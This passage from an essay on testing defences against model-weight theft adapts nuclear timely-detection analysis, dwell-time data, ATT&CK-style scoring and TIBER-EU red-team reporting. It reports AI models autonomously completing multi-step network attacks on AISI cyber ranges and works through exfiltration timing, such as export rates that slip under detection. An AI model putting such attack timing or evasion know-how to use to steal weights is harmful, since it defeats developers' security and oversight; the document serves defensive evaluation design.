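A developer that discovers a slow leak after six months has still lost the model. An alert prevents a theft only if the defenders can act on it before the attacker finishes, so a test has to compare their speed with the attacker's. In the sample exercise, the alert came three hours after the export began, and the defenders took another three hours to cut the connection. Nuclear security engineers have made this kind of comparison since the 1970s, and their method needs few changes to work for data.

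### Alarms that come too late

Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a well-known textbook on physical protection, gives little weight to deterrence. *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013) summarises her rule that a site needs a high chance of detecting an attacker and enough delay for somebody to respond.

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from its international training course, guards can interrupt an attack only if they learn of it early enough to arrive before the attacker finishes. Sandia, the US nuclear weapons laboratory that developed the method, calls this the principle of timely detection. The critical detection point is the last sensor on the attacker's route that can alert the guards early enough.

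To find the latest point at which an alarm still gives guards enough time to respond, analysts count backwards from the end of the attack. In an example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a thief needs 60 seconds to free an object from its tie-downs, 10 to leave through an emergency exit, 30 to cross open ground and 10 to climb the fence. The guards need 100 seconds to respond. An alarm on the emergency exit is too late, because the thief will be gone in 50 seconds. An alarm that goes off as he starts on the tie-downs leaves 110 seconds, which is just enough.

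The probability of interruption is the chance that at least one alarm goes off in time. If the sensors work independently, and those up to the critical detection point have detection probabilities P₁ to Pₖ, it is:

> probability of interruption = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₖ)

Sensors after the critical detection point don't appear in the formula at all.

This version treats every time as fixed. Sandia's fuller model, EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), allows for guards who are sometimes slow and attackers who are sometimes quick. It is still simple enough that Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, could run it on a pocket calculator. They add up the chance of success at each sensor, given that all the earlier ones failed to raise the alarm:

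> P(I) = P(A₁)P(R₁) + (1 − P(A₁))P(A₂)P(R₂) + (1 − P(A₁))(1 − P(A₂))P(A₃)P(R₃) + …

P(A) is the chance that a sensor notices the attacker multiplied by the chance that the message reaches the guards. P(R) is the chance that they then arrive before he finishes, which the calculator approximates as:

> P(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.7m/s))

Here m is the attacker's average remaining time minus the guards' average response time, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two times. If the two averages are equal, the guards have a 50% chance of responding in time.

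In Bennett and Sasser's example, a saboteur climbs a fence and goes through two locked doors. An alarm has a 90% chance of reaching the guards, who take four minutes on average to respond.

| Sensor | Chance of noticing him | Time he still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera outside the building | 30% | 7.6 minutes |
| First locked door | 97% | 3.6 minutes |
| Second locked door | 97% | 6 seconds |

The probability of interruption is only 35%, even though two of the three sensors almost never miss. The first door's alarm usually comes slightly too late, and the second door's always comes too late. Raising the camera's detection probability from 30% to 80% would raise the probability of interruption to 75%. Halving the response time instead would raise it to 91%, because the first door's alarm would then come early enough.

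### The same calculation for data

For model weights, the attacker's last task is the export, and the defenders "arrive" when they cut it off. They prevent the loss if:

> time to detect + time to contain < size of the usable copy ÷ export rate

The time to detect runs from the start of the export to its detection, and the time to contain runs from detection until the attacker can't export any more. In the sample exercise each takes 3 hours. The total of 6 hours passes if the attacker is exporting the full file, which takes 11.1 hours, but fails if the attacker is exporting a 4-bit copy, which takes 5.6 hours.

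The formula also gives the latest time an alert would be useful, which is three hours before the copy would be complete, because the defenders needed that long to contain the attack.

| Usable copy | Complete at hour | Latest useful alert | The actual alert, at hour 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB (original file) | 63.1 | 60.1 | 5.1 hours early |
| 500 GB (4 bits per weight) | 57.6 | 54.6 | 27 minutes late |
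| 144 GB (1.15 bits per weight) | 53.6 | 50.6 | 4.4 hours late |

If containment takes three hours, the defenders need an alert at least 1.4 hours before the export of the smallest copy starts. Any alarm on outgoing traffic, however sensitive, would come too late to save the weights. The defenders would have to notice the administrator's login at hour 30 or the access to the weights at hour 50.

For example, suppose the developer has a 20% chance of immediately noticing the login, a 30% chance of immediately noticing the access and a 95% chance of immediately noticing the export. If the thief needs the 4-bit copy, all three alarms are early enough, and the probability of interruption is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.05, or about 97%. If the 144-gigabyte copy is enough, the export alarm comes too late to count, and the probability falls to 44%.

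Automatic disconnection could cut containment time from hours to seconds. The export alarm would then be useful again, as long as it went off within the first 1.6 hours. But a false alarm would cut off paying customers, which is one reason a developer might want a person to decide whether to disconnect. A test should include that person's decision and any wait for someone with the authority to make it.

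Sandia's measure of a site's effectiveness also includes the chance that the guards win once they arrive. The equivalent for data is the chance that cutting the connection ends the theft. A red team that loses one connection may have another ready, so the organisers should let it try its other routes before they stop the containment clock.

A data thief can also work more slowly to avoid detection. In Sandia's software, analysts choose between force, stealth and deceit, each with its own detection chances and delays. Organisers could likewise test both a fast export and a slow one, since a developer may stop one and miss the other.

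### Where the clock starts

A developer could truthfully advertise that it detected the sample attack in 3 hours, and a critic could truthfully reply that it took 55.

| Clock starts at | Time until the alert | Time until the connection was cut |
|---|---|---|
| First foothold (hour 0) | 55 hours | 58 hours |
| Administrator's login (hour 30) | 25 hours | 28 hours |
| Access to the weights (hour 50) | 5 hours | 8 hours |
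| Start of export (hour 52) | 3 hours | 6 hours |

If the defenders must cut off the attack within 24 hours, the developer fails on the first two clocks and passes on the others.

The starting point makes no difference if the organisers use the same one for both sides. Measured from the foothold, the attacker needed 63.1 hours to take the full file and the defenders stopped the attack after 58, leaving 5.1 hours to spare. The margin is the same when both times are measured from the start of the export. Comparing the defenders' 58 hours with the 11.1 hours of the export alone would make a pass look like a clear failure.

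A fixed limit that starts at the foothold rewards defenders for catching the attacker early. When a usable copy of the weights is small, catching the attacker early may be the only way to save them. But the result also depends on the red team's schedule. If the team gets in on a Friday and takes the weekend off, the defenders' time grows by two days.

When a copy outside counts as the loss, organisers should measure the pass mark from the start of export so they can compare the result directly with the time a theft takes. They should still report the time from the foothold, which shows how long an intruder could look around. If access to the weights counts as the loss, the time from the start of export is irrelevant, and the defenders in the sample exercise would have had to find and remove the team before hour 50.

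### Why average times mislead

Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), a worked exercise from the same course, shows how much average times alone can overstate the chance of interrupting an attack. A saboteur wants to blow up plutonium in a reactor building. After reaching the building, he needs another 164 seconds on average, and the guards take 146 seconds on average to respond. If both sides always took their average times, the guards would have 18 seconds to spare and the probability of interruption would be about 78%. EASI gives 54%, mainly because the guards' response time has a standard deviation of 44 seconds, so they are often too slow.

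Cutting the average response to 90 seconds raises the probability to 88%, and adding two minutes of delay at the plutonium raises it to 99%. With both changes, another sensor on the fence makes no visible difference.

Averages can be even more misleading for a developer. Suppose a developer stops nine exports out of ten within an hour but takes 30 hours to stop the tenth, because the only person who understands the alert is on holiday. Its average is at most 3.9 hours, well below the 5.6 hours a thief needs to export a 4-bit copy of the sample model, but it would still lose the model in one attempt out of ten.

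A criterion should set a time limit that defenders must meet in nearly every trial. Organisers can repeat the export stage many times with dummy data, without breaking in again each time, and report the slowest response as well as the median. The trials should include nights and weekends, which make up about 70% of the week if working hours are 8am to 6pm, Monday to Friday.

### How quickly real attacks move

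Three security companies published timing figures from break-ins they investigated. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) and Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) give the dwell time, which is how long an attacker was inside before anyone noticed. The *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) from Unit 42, the investigations arm of Palo Alto Networks, gives the time from the first break-in to confirmed data theft.

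| Source | Main timing figures | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Median dwell time of 14 days; 122 days for espionage | Its investigations of targeted attacks in 2025 |
| Sophos | Median dwell time of 3 days; data left about 79 hours after the start | 661 selected cases, 84% from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees |
| Unit 42 | Median of 2 days to data theft; 72 minutes or less in the fastest quarter | More than 750 cases, with a trend towards larger organisations with more mature security |

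The sample red team began exporting data after 52 hours, close to Unit 42's median. Defenders noticed the team after 55 hours, but the median intruder in Mandiant's espionage cases went unnoticed more than 50 times as long. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers hide on equipment that security software often doesn't cover, intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average.

The espionage dwell time is the most relevant one for weight theft. Many criminals want the victim to know about the attack because they plan to demand money. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers informed the victim 44% of the time. A government that has stolen a model has no reason to announce it, so a median that includes ransomware makes defenders look faster at detecting intrusions than they would be against that government.

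Even the espionage figure is probably too low, because it leaves out intruders who were never discovered. The companies also choose which cases to include, and they sell the services that are supposed to speed up detection, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

Unit 42's 72-minute figure sounds more alarming in a company summary than in the full report. The full report gives it as the cut-off for the fastest quarter of intrusions, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. The summary, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), describes it as the time attackers needed to take data in "the fastest cases", "4X faster than last year". But the share of cases in which data left within an hour rose only from 19% to 22%, so a small shift in the number of fast attacks moved the cut-off a long way.

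Palo Alto Networks attributes the acceleration to AI. Sophos, covering almost the same months, verified only one case of an attacker using generative AI, a deepfake video that the target reported promptly. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. All three describe attacks from before 2026, so they don't show how fast an attacker with current models would be. Organisers who want to measure this should give the red team those models.

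None of these figures measures how long it takes to steal a terabyte. Unit 42 measures the time to confirmed data theft, which could involve only a folder of contracts. The Sophos figure is more useful because it measures the time from data leaving the network to detection of the attack, which was only 1.87 hours. At the sample exercise's rate, a thief would move 168 gigabytes in that time, more than the 144-gigabyte copy, before defenders began to respond. Detecting a theft of weights may take longer, because in some ransomware cases defenders probably noticed the attack only when the attackers encrypted files after the theft.

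### What late detection is still worth

Nuclear sites also plan for discovering a theft after the material has gone. Sicherman's *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, lists four benefits of being able to discover a theft soon enough. Investigators are more likely to find the cause, officials are less likely to fall for a hoax, the search for the material can start sooner, and an absence of alarms is better evidence that nothing is missing.

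Three of these, all but recovery, apply to weights. Finding the cause lets a developer close the route before the thief comes back for the next model, but the records this requires may not be kept long enough. Mandiant warns that the standard 90 days of logs is too short for intrusions that last a year, and Sophos found firewalls that by default kept records for only seven days, or even one. Without the records, the developer may not know whether the thief copied a quarter of the file or all of it, and would have to assume all of it.

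If someone claims to have the weights and demands money, good records also let the developer check whether enough data left its network for the claim to be true. If the theft is real, an early warning gives governments time to prepare for misuse and lets other developers look for the same intruder on their own networks.

Sicherman calculates the chance of late detection as a curve that rises over time as daily checks, monthly inventories and yearly audits are carried out. His most useful point for a test is that repeating a check helps less than one might expect. If a check had a 50% chance of revealing a theft and every repeat were equally effective, four checks would reveal it 94% of the time. But an insider who has falsified the records once can probably do it again. In one of Sicherman's examples, the chance falls from 50% at the first check to 10%, 7% and 5% at the next three, so all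 four together reveal the theft only about 60% of the time. An employee who does the check himself may have almost no chance of being caught by it. A developer that reviews the same logs in the same way every night therefore can't count each review as an independent chance of detection.

The curve doesn't show how much better it is to discover a theft after two days than after three, for example. Sicherman notes that somebody has to judge this separately.

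The IAEA's deadlines for detecting diverted nuclear material roughly match the time a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts, so that other governments can still react before the weapon exists. Its traditional goal is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

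Developers have much less time to respond when weights are stolen. A thief with the right hardware ready could run the model the same day, though a heavily compressed copy would first need some repair training. Even if the developer discovers the theft during that training, it probably won't know where the copy is. A one-month deadline would be far too long for preventing misuse, but it could still be reasonable for closing the route before the next theft.

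### Whether an unnoticed theft should score worse

The US government's standards for cabinets that hold classified papers treat unnoticed theft as more dangerous than obvious theft. They cover forced entry, which leaves obvious damage, covert entry, which only a trained inspector would discover, and surreptitious entry, which even an inspector would miss. Under one edition of the federal specification, a Class 6 cabinet has to resist surreptitious entry for 20 man-hours and covert entry for 30 man-minutes, but it doesn't have to resist forced entry.

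According to GSA's *Security Containers Contacts*, a page from the agency that runs the federal programme, the alternative is a Class 5 cabinet, which gives the same protection plus ten minutes against forced entry. It typically holds weapons, cash or jewels, although it can also hold classified papers. The extra ten minutes make sense for weapons because a stolen gun is just as dangerous after the theft is discovered. Somebody who finds a smashed cabinet of classified papers knows that the secrets are compromised and can change the plans or codes they describe.

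Model weights are information, but like a stolen gun, they keep working after the theft is discovered. If an attacker gets a usable copy out, the developer has failed to protect the model, even if an alert comes a minute later. If detecting a completed theft counted as a pass, a developer could improve its grade with alarms that go off only after the weights are gone.

If the organisers use a score instead of a pass or fail, defenders should score lower for a theft they don't notice than for one they do. An unnoticed thief can stay and take the next model too, and nobody is warned that the first was stolen.

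Testing detection also helps officials judge whether weights have already been stolen. Suppose outside experts think there is a 20% chance that someone has stolen a developer's weights, before considering that the developer has noticed nothing. If the developer would notice 90% of such thefts, its silence reduces the chance to about 2%. If it would notice only 10%, the chance is still about 18%. A red team that takes the weights unnoticed therefore gives officials a reason to doubt the developer's past reports as well as its defences.

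Scoring an export as "unnoticed" requires a deadline, because an exercise that ends with the export gives the defenders no time to discover it. The organisers could wait 30 days before telling the security staff, while a small group of referees keeps the secret. They would also have to define what counts as noticing. An alert that nobody read, or that somebody read and dismissed as a fault, shouldn't count.

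The Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has long measured detection as well as break-ins. Under a memo from DOT&E (2014), testers consider how well a system's defenders can protect data, detect unauthorised activity, react to it and restore the system. DOT&E (2016) later told test teams to prepare methods ranging from "difficult to detect" to "easy to detect", and to use them in that order. The order matters because defenders who have caught one obvious attack will be watching for the next.

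The same order suits a search for the fastest export that goes unnoticed. The team would start by sending dummy data slowly and double the rate until the defenders noticed, holding each rate for as long as a theft at that speed would take. If the defenders first noticed at 40 megabits per second, they would have missed the export at 20, a rate at which a thief could take the 144-gigabyte copy in 16 hours.

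## Giving credit for partial progress along an attack

Suppose the organisers of the sample exercise count the weights as lost only when the whole terabyte has been exported. If the defenders had cut the connection at hour 63 instead of hour 58, the developer would still have passed, even though 990 gigabytes would already have left and the rest would have taken only seven more minutes. A developer that removed the red team before it obtained its first useful login would get the same result, though its defences are clearly better.

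A pass or fail grade is also a poor measure of progress. A developer might fail two years in a row, the first time because nobody noticed the attack and the second because an alert came half an hour late. Its engineers would have done a lot of good work in between, but the record would show no change. The NRC's old "marginal" grade, for plants that lost only part of a target set, was a simple way to record how close an attack came to succeeding. Cybersecurity testers use more detailed methods, which all start by dividing the attack into stages.

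### Dividing an attack into stages

The best-known way to divide an attack into stages is the kill chain, which the American defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. The attacker researches the target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, uses a software flaw to run it, installs a lasting way in, sets up remote control, and then pursues his goal. He has to complete all seven stages, so the defenders can stop him by blocking any one of them.

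The kill chain is a poor fit for weight theft because its first six stages are about getting in. The sample team had finished those stages by about hour 0. The administrator's login, the access to the weights and the export would all fall into the seventh stage, so an attacker scored by stage would get nearly full marks for gaining a foothold.

ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the later part of an attack in more detail. It groups techniques by their immediate aims, which it calls "tactics", such as stealing logins, moving between machines or exfiltrating data. Attackers can skip tactics, repeat them or use them in any order, so organisers can use ATT&CK's vocabulary but can't treat its list of tactics as a ready-made scale.

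The categories also change. D3 Security reports that in 2026 MITRE is replacing the tactic Defense Evasion with two others, Stealth and Impair Defenses. A red team that hid its tools and switched off an alarm would have used one tactic under the old version and two under the new one. Organisers who want to compare results over several years should define their own stages and keep them fixed.

### Counting steps on a cyber range

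The simplest score is the number of stages the attacker completed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it to measure how well AI models can hack on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete control. According to AISI, the network has four subnets and about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

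In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of the range. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished but got halfway on average, completing 16 steps. If only finished attacks counted, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that couldn't take the first step.

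An average can still give the wrong picture of a typical attempt. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps total 220, and the three complete ones account for 96. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, so Mythos Preview tended either to finish or to get stuck well short of step 22. Test organisers should report how far each attempt got, along with the average.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* followed in May with results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

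In April, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower after getting stuck on the ordinary computers in front of the industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Similarly, if a red team testing weight protection never gets past the login, its low score doesn't show whether the developer's limits on outgoing data work.

The latest results, from 1 December, are for a much harder range called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. The median run took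 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra solved all 11 runs it finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) that an infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI sensibly left that run out, much as the NRC set aside exercises it called indeterminate.

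Zero Energy is closer to a real developer's network than the older ranges because nobody designed the way through it. The models found attack paths that AISI hadn't intentionally placed there. This makes it hard to list the steps beforehand, since a team may take a route that isn't on the list. Organisers can instead define stages by what the team has achieved, such as reading the weights, regardless of the method.

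### What the count leaves out

Counting completed steps gives every step equal credit, even though some are much harder than others. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports that the model's average success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on avoiding detection.

The position of the hard step also affects the score. Imagine a ten-step attack in which nine steps always work and one works 52% of the time. The attacker completes an average of 9.52 steps if the hard step comes last, but only 5.2 if it comes first. The attacker finishes the whole attack 52% of the time in both cases, so the developer is equally safe, but its defences look much weaker when the hard step comes last.

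AISI's April and May ranges also had no active defenders and no penalties for actions that would set off alerts. Zero Energy had no security team watching either, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An attacker who completes 20 steps in such a network might have lost access at step 3 in one with competent defenders. A government testing a developer would face defenders, so it should record what they noticed at each stage.

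The most serious problem with counting steps is that it gives too little credit for shortcuts. Suppose the organisers list ten steps towards the main cluster, and the red team finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a research server after completing three. The team would score 3 out of 10 despite having the whole model. Giving credit for the furthest stage reached, even if the team skipped earlier ones, would fix this.

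### Blocked, detected or missed

A fuller record includes the defenders' result at each stage as well as the attacker's. MITRE does this for commercial security software. Its testers imitate the methods of real hacking groups step by step on networks where a vendor has installed its product, and they record how the product responds.

MITRE assesses blocking and detection separately. According to the vendor N-able, a product is labeled "blocked" if it stops an action and "none" if it doesn't. Detection has more grades, and on the scale the vendor Cynet describes, the best products identify the attacker's technique or tactic. "General" ranks below that and means the product alerted that something malicious happened without explaining what or how. "Telemetry" means the product recorded the activity without flagging it as malicious, and "none" means it recorded nothing.

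The telemetry grade would be useful in a test of weight protection. If the logs show a large transfer that nobody flagged, the developer can reconstruct the theft afterwards but couldn't have stopped it. For a simpler record, organisers can label each stage blocked, detected but not blocked, or missed. A developer that missed a stage needs better monitoring there, while one that detected it but failed to stop it needs a faster response.

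*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that PIVOT, a rival programme from the testing company SE Labs, makes a similar distinction. PIVOT is supposed to separate products that interrupt an attack before significant harm from those that detect it but let the attacker move further into the network. Its first results are due in January 2027.

MITRE's 2025 round shows how much the score depends on how finely the testers divide the attack. According to Sophos, a participating vendor, one scenario had 7 steps and 62 sub-steps, and the other had 9 steps and 28 sub-steps. The first scenario makes up 44% of the total by steps but 69% by sub-steps. A developer that helps write the list of steps could raise its score by splitting the stages it handles well into many small ones.

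Sophos advertises "100% detection" in that round, with the highest grade for 86 of the 90 sub-steps. According to a footnote, this was in the "Configuration Change" run. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that in an earlier round, vendors had a day after the detection tests to change their settings, for example by adding detection rules, and then took a retest. A retest is a good way to check a repair, but it doesn't show what the product would have caught the first time, and a real thief doesn't give the defenders a day to adjust. A government should publish the first attempt and the retest separately, if it publishes either.

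A product could also get perfect marks by treating everything as an attack. MITRE therefore included a test in which every action was harmless, and three of the 11 vendors, including Sophos, blocked some of those actions, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. Organisers testing a developer could likewise mix ordinary large transfers, such as backups, with the red team's exports and count how many of the ordinary transfers the defenders block.

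MITRE (2025) doesn't rank the vendors or combine the labels into a grade. This avoids arbitrary weights, but Forrester found that many security staff struggled to interpret so much data without any judgement about which outcomes were better. MITRE may be changing this, as its *RSAC 2026* advertises a "unified scoring framework" and "no vendor-controlled results" for the 2026 round.

Another difficulty is keeping companies in the tests. Poireault reported that the number of vendors fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, conceded that the team may have made the 2025 test too hard. Forrester thought some vendors had put their own product work first. AI developers could leave joint exercises with the government just as easily, because the June memorandum relies on companies to volunteer.

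### Estimating the chance at each stage

Neither a count nor a set of labels gives the probability that an attacker will get the weights. To estimate it, organisers can estimate the attacker's chance of getting through each stage and multiply the results. With four stages at 50% each:

> 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

Multiplying the success rates of separate stages can make a defence look stronger than it is, because one administrator's login may open every stage, such as several separate stores of the weights. Suppose an attack has four stages, and the attacker has a 50% chance of stealing that login and no other way through. The attacker completes the attack 50% of the time, eight times as often as the 6.25% that multiplication predicts. Measuring each stage separately would not reveal the problem, because the success rate for each would still be 50%.

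A partly shared weakness does nearly as much damage. Suppose 20% of attackers steal the login and get through everything. The other 80% have to defeat each stage separately and have a 37.5% chance each time. Each stage by itself still lets half of all attackers through, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. The chance of getting through all four is:

> 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁴ = 21.6%

The real risk, 21.6%, is more than three times the 6.25% that simple multiplication gives, and nearly all of it comes from the stolen login. If the developer added a fifth stage of the same kind, the multiplied figure would halve to about 3%, but the real risk would fall only to 20.6%, because the login opens the new stage too. Protecting the login would reduce the risk much more.

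Stages can also depend on each other in the defenders' favour. If an attacker sets off an alarm at the first stage, defenders may be looking for him at the second, so his chances there are worse than average.

The correct calculation uses the attacker's chance at each stage after he has got through the earlier ones:

> P(whole attack) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

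If one login opens everything, the four numbers are 50%, 100%, 100% and 100%, and the formula correctly gives 50%. The formula always holds, but to use it the organisers need to observe attackers at each stage who have already completed the earlier stages.

Estimates for separate stages also need many attempts, because small errors compound when the estimates are multiplied together. A team that gets through a stage in 5 of 10 attempts could easily have a true chance of 30% or 70%. If the true chance were 30% at each of the four stages, the chance of a complete attack would be 0.8%. At 70% per stage, it would be 24%. Human red teams usually attack once, so any percentages they give for separate stages are mostly expert judgement.

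AI attackers make it affordable to repeat an attack many times. At the median cost on Zero Energy, a dozen complete runs by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000. Organisers could run them against a replica of the developer's network to see which stages succeed or fail together. A replica probably won't reproduce the staff, so the estimates would be least reliable for stages where someone must notice and act on an alert.

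### Flags and leg-ups

A red team that never gets past an early stage provides no evidence about the later ones. European financial regulators address this in TIBER-EU, their framework for red-team tests of banks and other financial companies, by letting the organisation under attack help the team advance. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes the guidance for the framework.

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the red team writes several attack scenarios and names the flags, or concrete targets, it has to reach in each. For model weights, one flag might be reading a particular weight file and another getting 500 gigabytes of dummy data to an outside machine. The team also divides its timetable into three phases, "in, through and out", in which it enters the systems, moves through them to act on the objective, and withdraws. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks.

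A red team may get stuck because it runs out of time, doesn't understand the business well enough, or can't get past the defences. The company can then give it a leg-up, such as access to an internal system or information about the next target. The control team (the few people in the company who run the test) and the test manager from the supervising authority must both agree, and can do so only if the red team has no other reasonable way forward. The plan has to describe each possible leg-up in advance, including the person responsible for granting it, the deadline, and the procedure for using it.

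The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires the red team to list in its final report the flags it reached, the flags it didn't reach and any leg-ups it received. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) requires the same information, along with what the defenders detected, in the shorter summary for senior managers and authorities. Someone who reads only the summary can therefore see whether the team needed help. The guidance doesn't combine the flags into a score.

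A flag the team captures after a leg-up supports only a conditional claim. Suppose the developer in the sample exercise had handed over the administrator's login at hour 30. Even if everything after that had happened as before, the organisers could conclude only that a team with this login can read the weights within 20 hours. They wouldn't know whether an outsider could get the login. If they thought an outsider had a 10% chance of getting it, and then an 80% chance of exporting a usable copy, the chance of the whole theft would be 8%. The test would have helped them estimate the 80%, but they would need other evidence for the 10%.

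Organisers should record the reason for each leg-up and keep the failed stage in the results, because the reason affects what the failure shows. If the team was making progress but ran out of time, a real attacker with another six months might well have got through. If the defenders found and removed the team three times, its need for help is evidence that the first barrier is good.

A team that breaks in by itself may have read staff email and collected other passwords along the way, which makes the next stage easier. It may also have left traces that defenders could follow. A team that is given a login has neither the extra knowledge nor the traces, so its results could understate or overstate what a real attacker would achieve.

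Some attackers would already have a login, so providing one isn't a head start. A test against the insider in RAND's OC3 class, for example, should start with his normal access. The claim being tested already assumes he has this access, so the organisers don't need to estimate how he got in.

AISI's older ranges have a built-in leg-up because the model starts with access to the network. Completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones therefore shows only what a model can do once it is inside. Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on Zero Energy. This was in effect an unplanned leg-up, and to the extent that the model relied on it, the 12 successful runs also support only a conditional claim.

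### The sample exercise on a six-stage scale

The scale below defines each stage by what the red team has achieved and also records what the defenders did.

| Stage | Reached at hour | Defenders' result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foothold in the network | 0 | Missed |
| 2. Administrator's login | 30 | Missed |
| 3. Access to the weights | 50 | Missed |
| 4. First weight data outside | 52 | Detected at hour 55, not blocked |
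| 5. 500 GB outside, enough for a 4-bit copy | 57.6 | Detected earlier, not blocked |
| 6. Whole 1,000 GB file outside | Not reached | Blocked at hour 58 |

The red team reached stage 5 of 6. If the defenders had cut the connection an hour earlier, 450 gigabytes would have left and the score would have been 4. For a team sending a 4-bit copy, that one-point difference would separate a complete model from an incomplete one. Going from stage 1 to stage 2 also adds one point, though nothing has been lost at either stage. An average score across several developers would hide this difference, so the organisers should decide beforehand which stage counts as the loss and publish the stage reached alongside the verdict.

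If the loss is at stage 6, the developer passed by one stage, a much narrower pass than if the team had reached only stage 2. If the loss is at stage 5, the developer failed by less than half an hour. The defenders' column is more useful to the developer's engineers because it shows that the defenders missed everything the team did in the first 52 hours. If the administrator's login also gave the team access to the weights and to the outgoing connection, stages 2, 3 and 4 were effectively one barrier. The engineers could separate them by requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. They could then give the team the login and repeat the test from stage 2 to see whether the new barrier holds.

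## Reporting findings instead of a verdict

To get a weakness repaired, somebody has to record it, assign it to a named person and set a deadline. A pass or fail result includes none of this information. When European authorities test banks, these records are the main product. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) states that a test "will not result in a 'pass or fail'" but will show everyone involved the bank's strengths and weaknesses.

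### Who takes part

TIBER-EU began as a voluntary scheme. The European Union (2022) then passed the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires selected banks and other financial companies to undergo "threat-led penetration testing". This is a staged attack modelled on intelligence about the groups most likely to target the company. A bank normally undergoes the test every three years. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), closely follow the ECB's TIBER-EU framework, so a bank can use it as a handbook for the legal test.

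The bank's control team keeps the test secret from everyone else at the bank. These people form the blue team, which includes the security staff who have to notice the attack, and they are supposed to learn about the test only afterwards. An outside intelligence company works out who might attack the bank and what they could discover beforehand, such as leaked passwords. It then proposes attack scenarios, and the control team picks at least three. A red team carries these out against the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. The EU's most significant banks must hire their red team from outside.

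A test manager from the financial authority oversees the work and approves the main documents. The Commission strongly encourages authorities to choose somebody who isn't also supervising the bank being tested. Bank staff can then discuss an embarrassing mistake without admitting it directly to their supervisor, although the supervisor sees the results later.

### Where each document goes

| Document | Author | Deadline | Recipients |
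|---|---|---|---|
| Red team test report | Red team | 4 weeks after the attack ends | Control team, then the blue team and test manager |
| Blue team test report | The bank's defenders | 10 weeks after the attack ends | Control team, then the red team and test manager |
| Test summary report | The bank | 8 weeks after the authority confirms that the first two reports are complete | The authority, for approval |
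| Remediation plan | The bank | Same as the summary | The authority and the bank's supervisor |
| Attestation | The authority | After it approves the summary and the plan | The bank, which can show it to other authorities |

The first two reports describe the same attack from both sides. The red team lists the weaknesses it found, with the severity and cause of each. The defenders go through the red team's steps and record which ones they detected, with log entries as evidence. The two teams then meet and replay the attack step by step. The ECB wants them to discuss what the red team could have achieved with more time and resources, and that discussion would be just as useful in a test of weight protection.

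The remediation plan must describe the shortcoming, its root cause and the proposed repair for every finding. It must also give an expected completion date, the staff responsible and the risk of not fixing the weakness. The bank proposes the date, and the Commission's rules don't limit how late it can be.

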